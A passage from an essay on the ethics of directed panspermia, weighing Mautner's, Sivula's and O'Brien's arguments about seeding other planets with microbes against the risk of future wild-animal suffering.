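where B(t) is the total mass of living things at time t. He estimates that the asteroids could support 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of life for the Sun's remaining five billion years, which gives 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years. By this measure, 60 kilograms of bacteria kept alive for 80 years count as much as a person who weighs 60 kilograms and lives to 80. Mautner says that the quality of life matters as well and that people may want to maximise conscious life, but the formula includes neither.

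He also calls any danger to all life an "infinite risk", which no finite benefit could justify. But he himself estimates that the universe could support about 3 × 10⁵⁹ kilogram-years of life, which is a finite amount. Losing it would be an enormous loss, but one could still compare it with other losses.

This view gives individual microbes little protection. Mautner would send microbes to young solar systems, where life is unlikely to have started. He thinks that if the new microbes did meet native ones, the two might merge into a new biology, and that "life will benefit" either way. Sagan would presumably think the new microbes had destroyed a treasure. Gros would avoid planets with multicellular life, but points out that people have never protected microbes, even on Earth.

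In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) gives a more careful argument for seeding, then raises objections to it. Earth will remain habitable for perhaps 1 to 3.5 billion more years, while other planets could support life for much longer. Life may be rare, and humans may die out before they can spread it. So if it is better for life to exist than not, people have some duty to send it elsewhere.

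To support the claim about value, Sivula changes the last-man example. The last person knows that all life will end after her death and could save some of it with a fair amount of effort, but she doesn't. He thinks most people would say she did wrong. If they are right, the example supports the idea that it is good for life to continue. It doesn't follow that she wronged any microbe, because a microbe that never exists doesn't miss anything, so its moral standing can't be the reason for creating it.

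### What the microbes might become

If seeding worked, the microbes might eventually evolve into animals that suffer. Tomasik complains that people who want to create new ecosystems almost always ignore this. Sivula points out that a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. If the population stays stable, only about two of a pair's offspring survive to replace them. Many others die before they can feel anything, but some starve or get eaten after becoming able to suffer.

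The philosopher Gary O'Brien thinks the same would happen elsewhere. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* summarises his argument in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021) that natural selection favours scarcity and conflict, which tend to go with suffering. It adds that selection may favour pain itself, because pain is effective at making animals avoid danger.

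One objection is that this reasoning would also require people to wipe out wild animals on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* replies by analogy that someone can object to conceiving a child whom the parents plan to abandon and still not want to kill orphans. That seems right, since existing animals usually try to stay alive, and nobody has to create new ones.

It is harder to show that suffering would outweigh pleasure. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether it does on Earth, and evolution on another planet might go differently or never produce animals. Life on Earth existed for roughly three billion years before animals appeared, and some of the planets that Gros wants to seed may not stay habitable that long. If only microbes ever lived there, the risk of suffering would be much smaller, but someone who values microbes only for the complex life that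 may evolve from them would also have little reason to seed the planet.

### Different grounds, different verdicts

| What gives a being standing | Warming a Mars with native microbes | Seeding a lifeless planet |
|---|---|---|
| Biological interests | Harm to the cells counts against it, and any benefit to them counts for it | Harms no native life, but is good for this reason only if creating more beings with interests is good |
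| Desire | No objection, unless microbes want things | Depends on what later animals want and whether they get it |
| Sentience | No objection, unless microbes feel | Depends on whether later animals' lives are good or bad |

None of these grounds alone supports Sagan's policy of leaving the whole planet untouched. Biological interests come closest, but anyone who gives them weight on Mars should also give them weight on Earth. If a person's health outweighs the interests of the bacteria an antibiotic kills, settlers' needs might also outweigh the interests of Martian microbes. Even if the microbes can feel, it would be hard to know whether warming the planet would make their lives better or worse, as Sebo says of attempts to help microbes generally.

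Biocentrists and sentientists disagree more sharply about seeding other planets with life. In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) say that biocentric theories support seeding because it would increase the amount of life and protect life from extinction on Earth. But they warn that it could create suffering on an astronomical scale. A biocentrist who thinks that more life is always better could therefore support a mission that a sentientist would want to stop. Koberlein reports that Sandberg and Soryl argue against seeding for now.

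Sivula also recommends waiting until people know more about suffering in nature and how common life is. People could still send microbes later, but couldn't remove them once they had spread across a planet. Mautner would object that humans may die out before they have another chance. That is a reason to reduce the risk of human extinction, which would also leave more time to decide whether to seed other planets.
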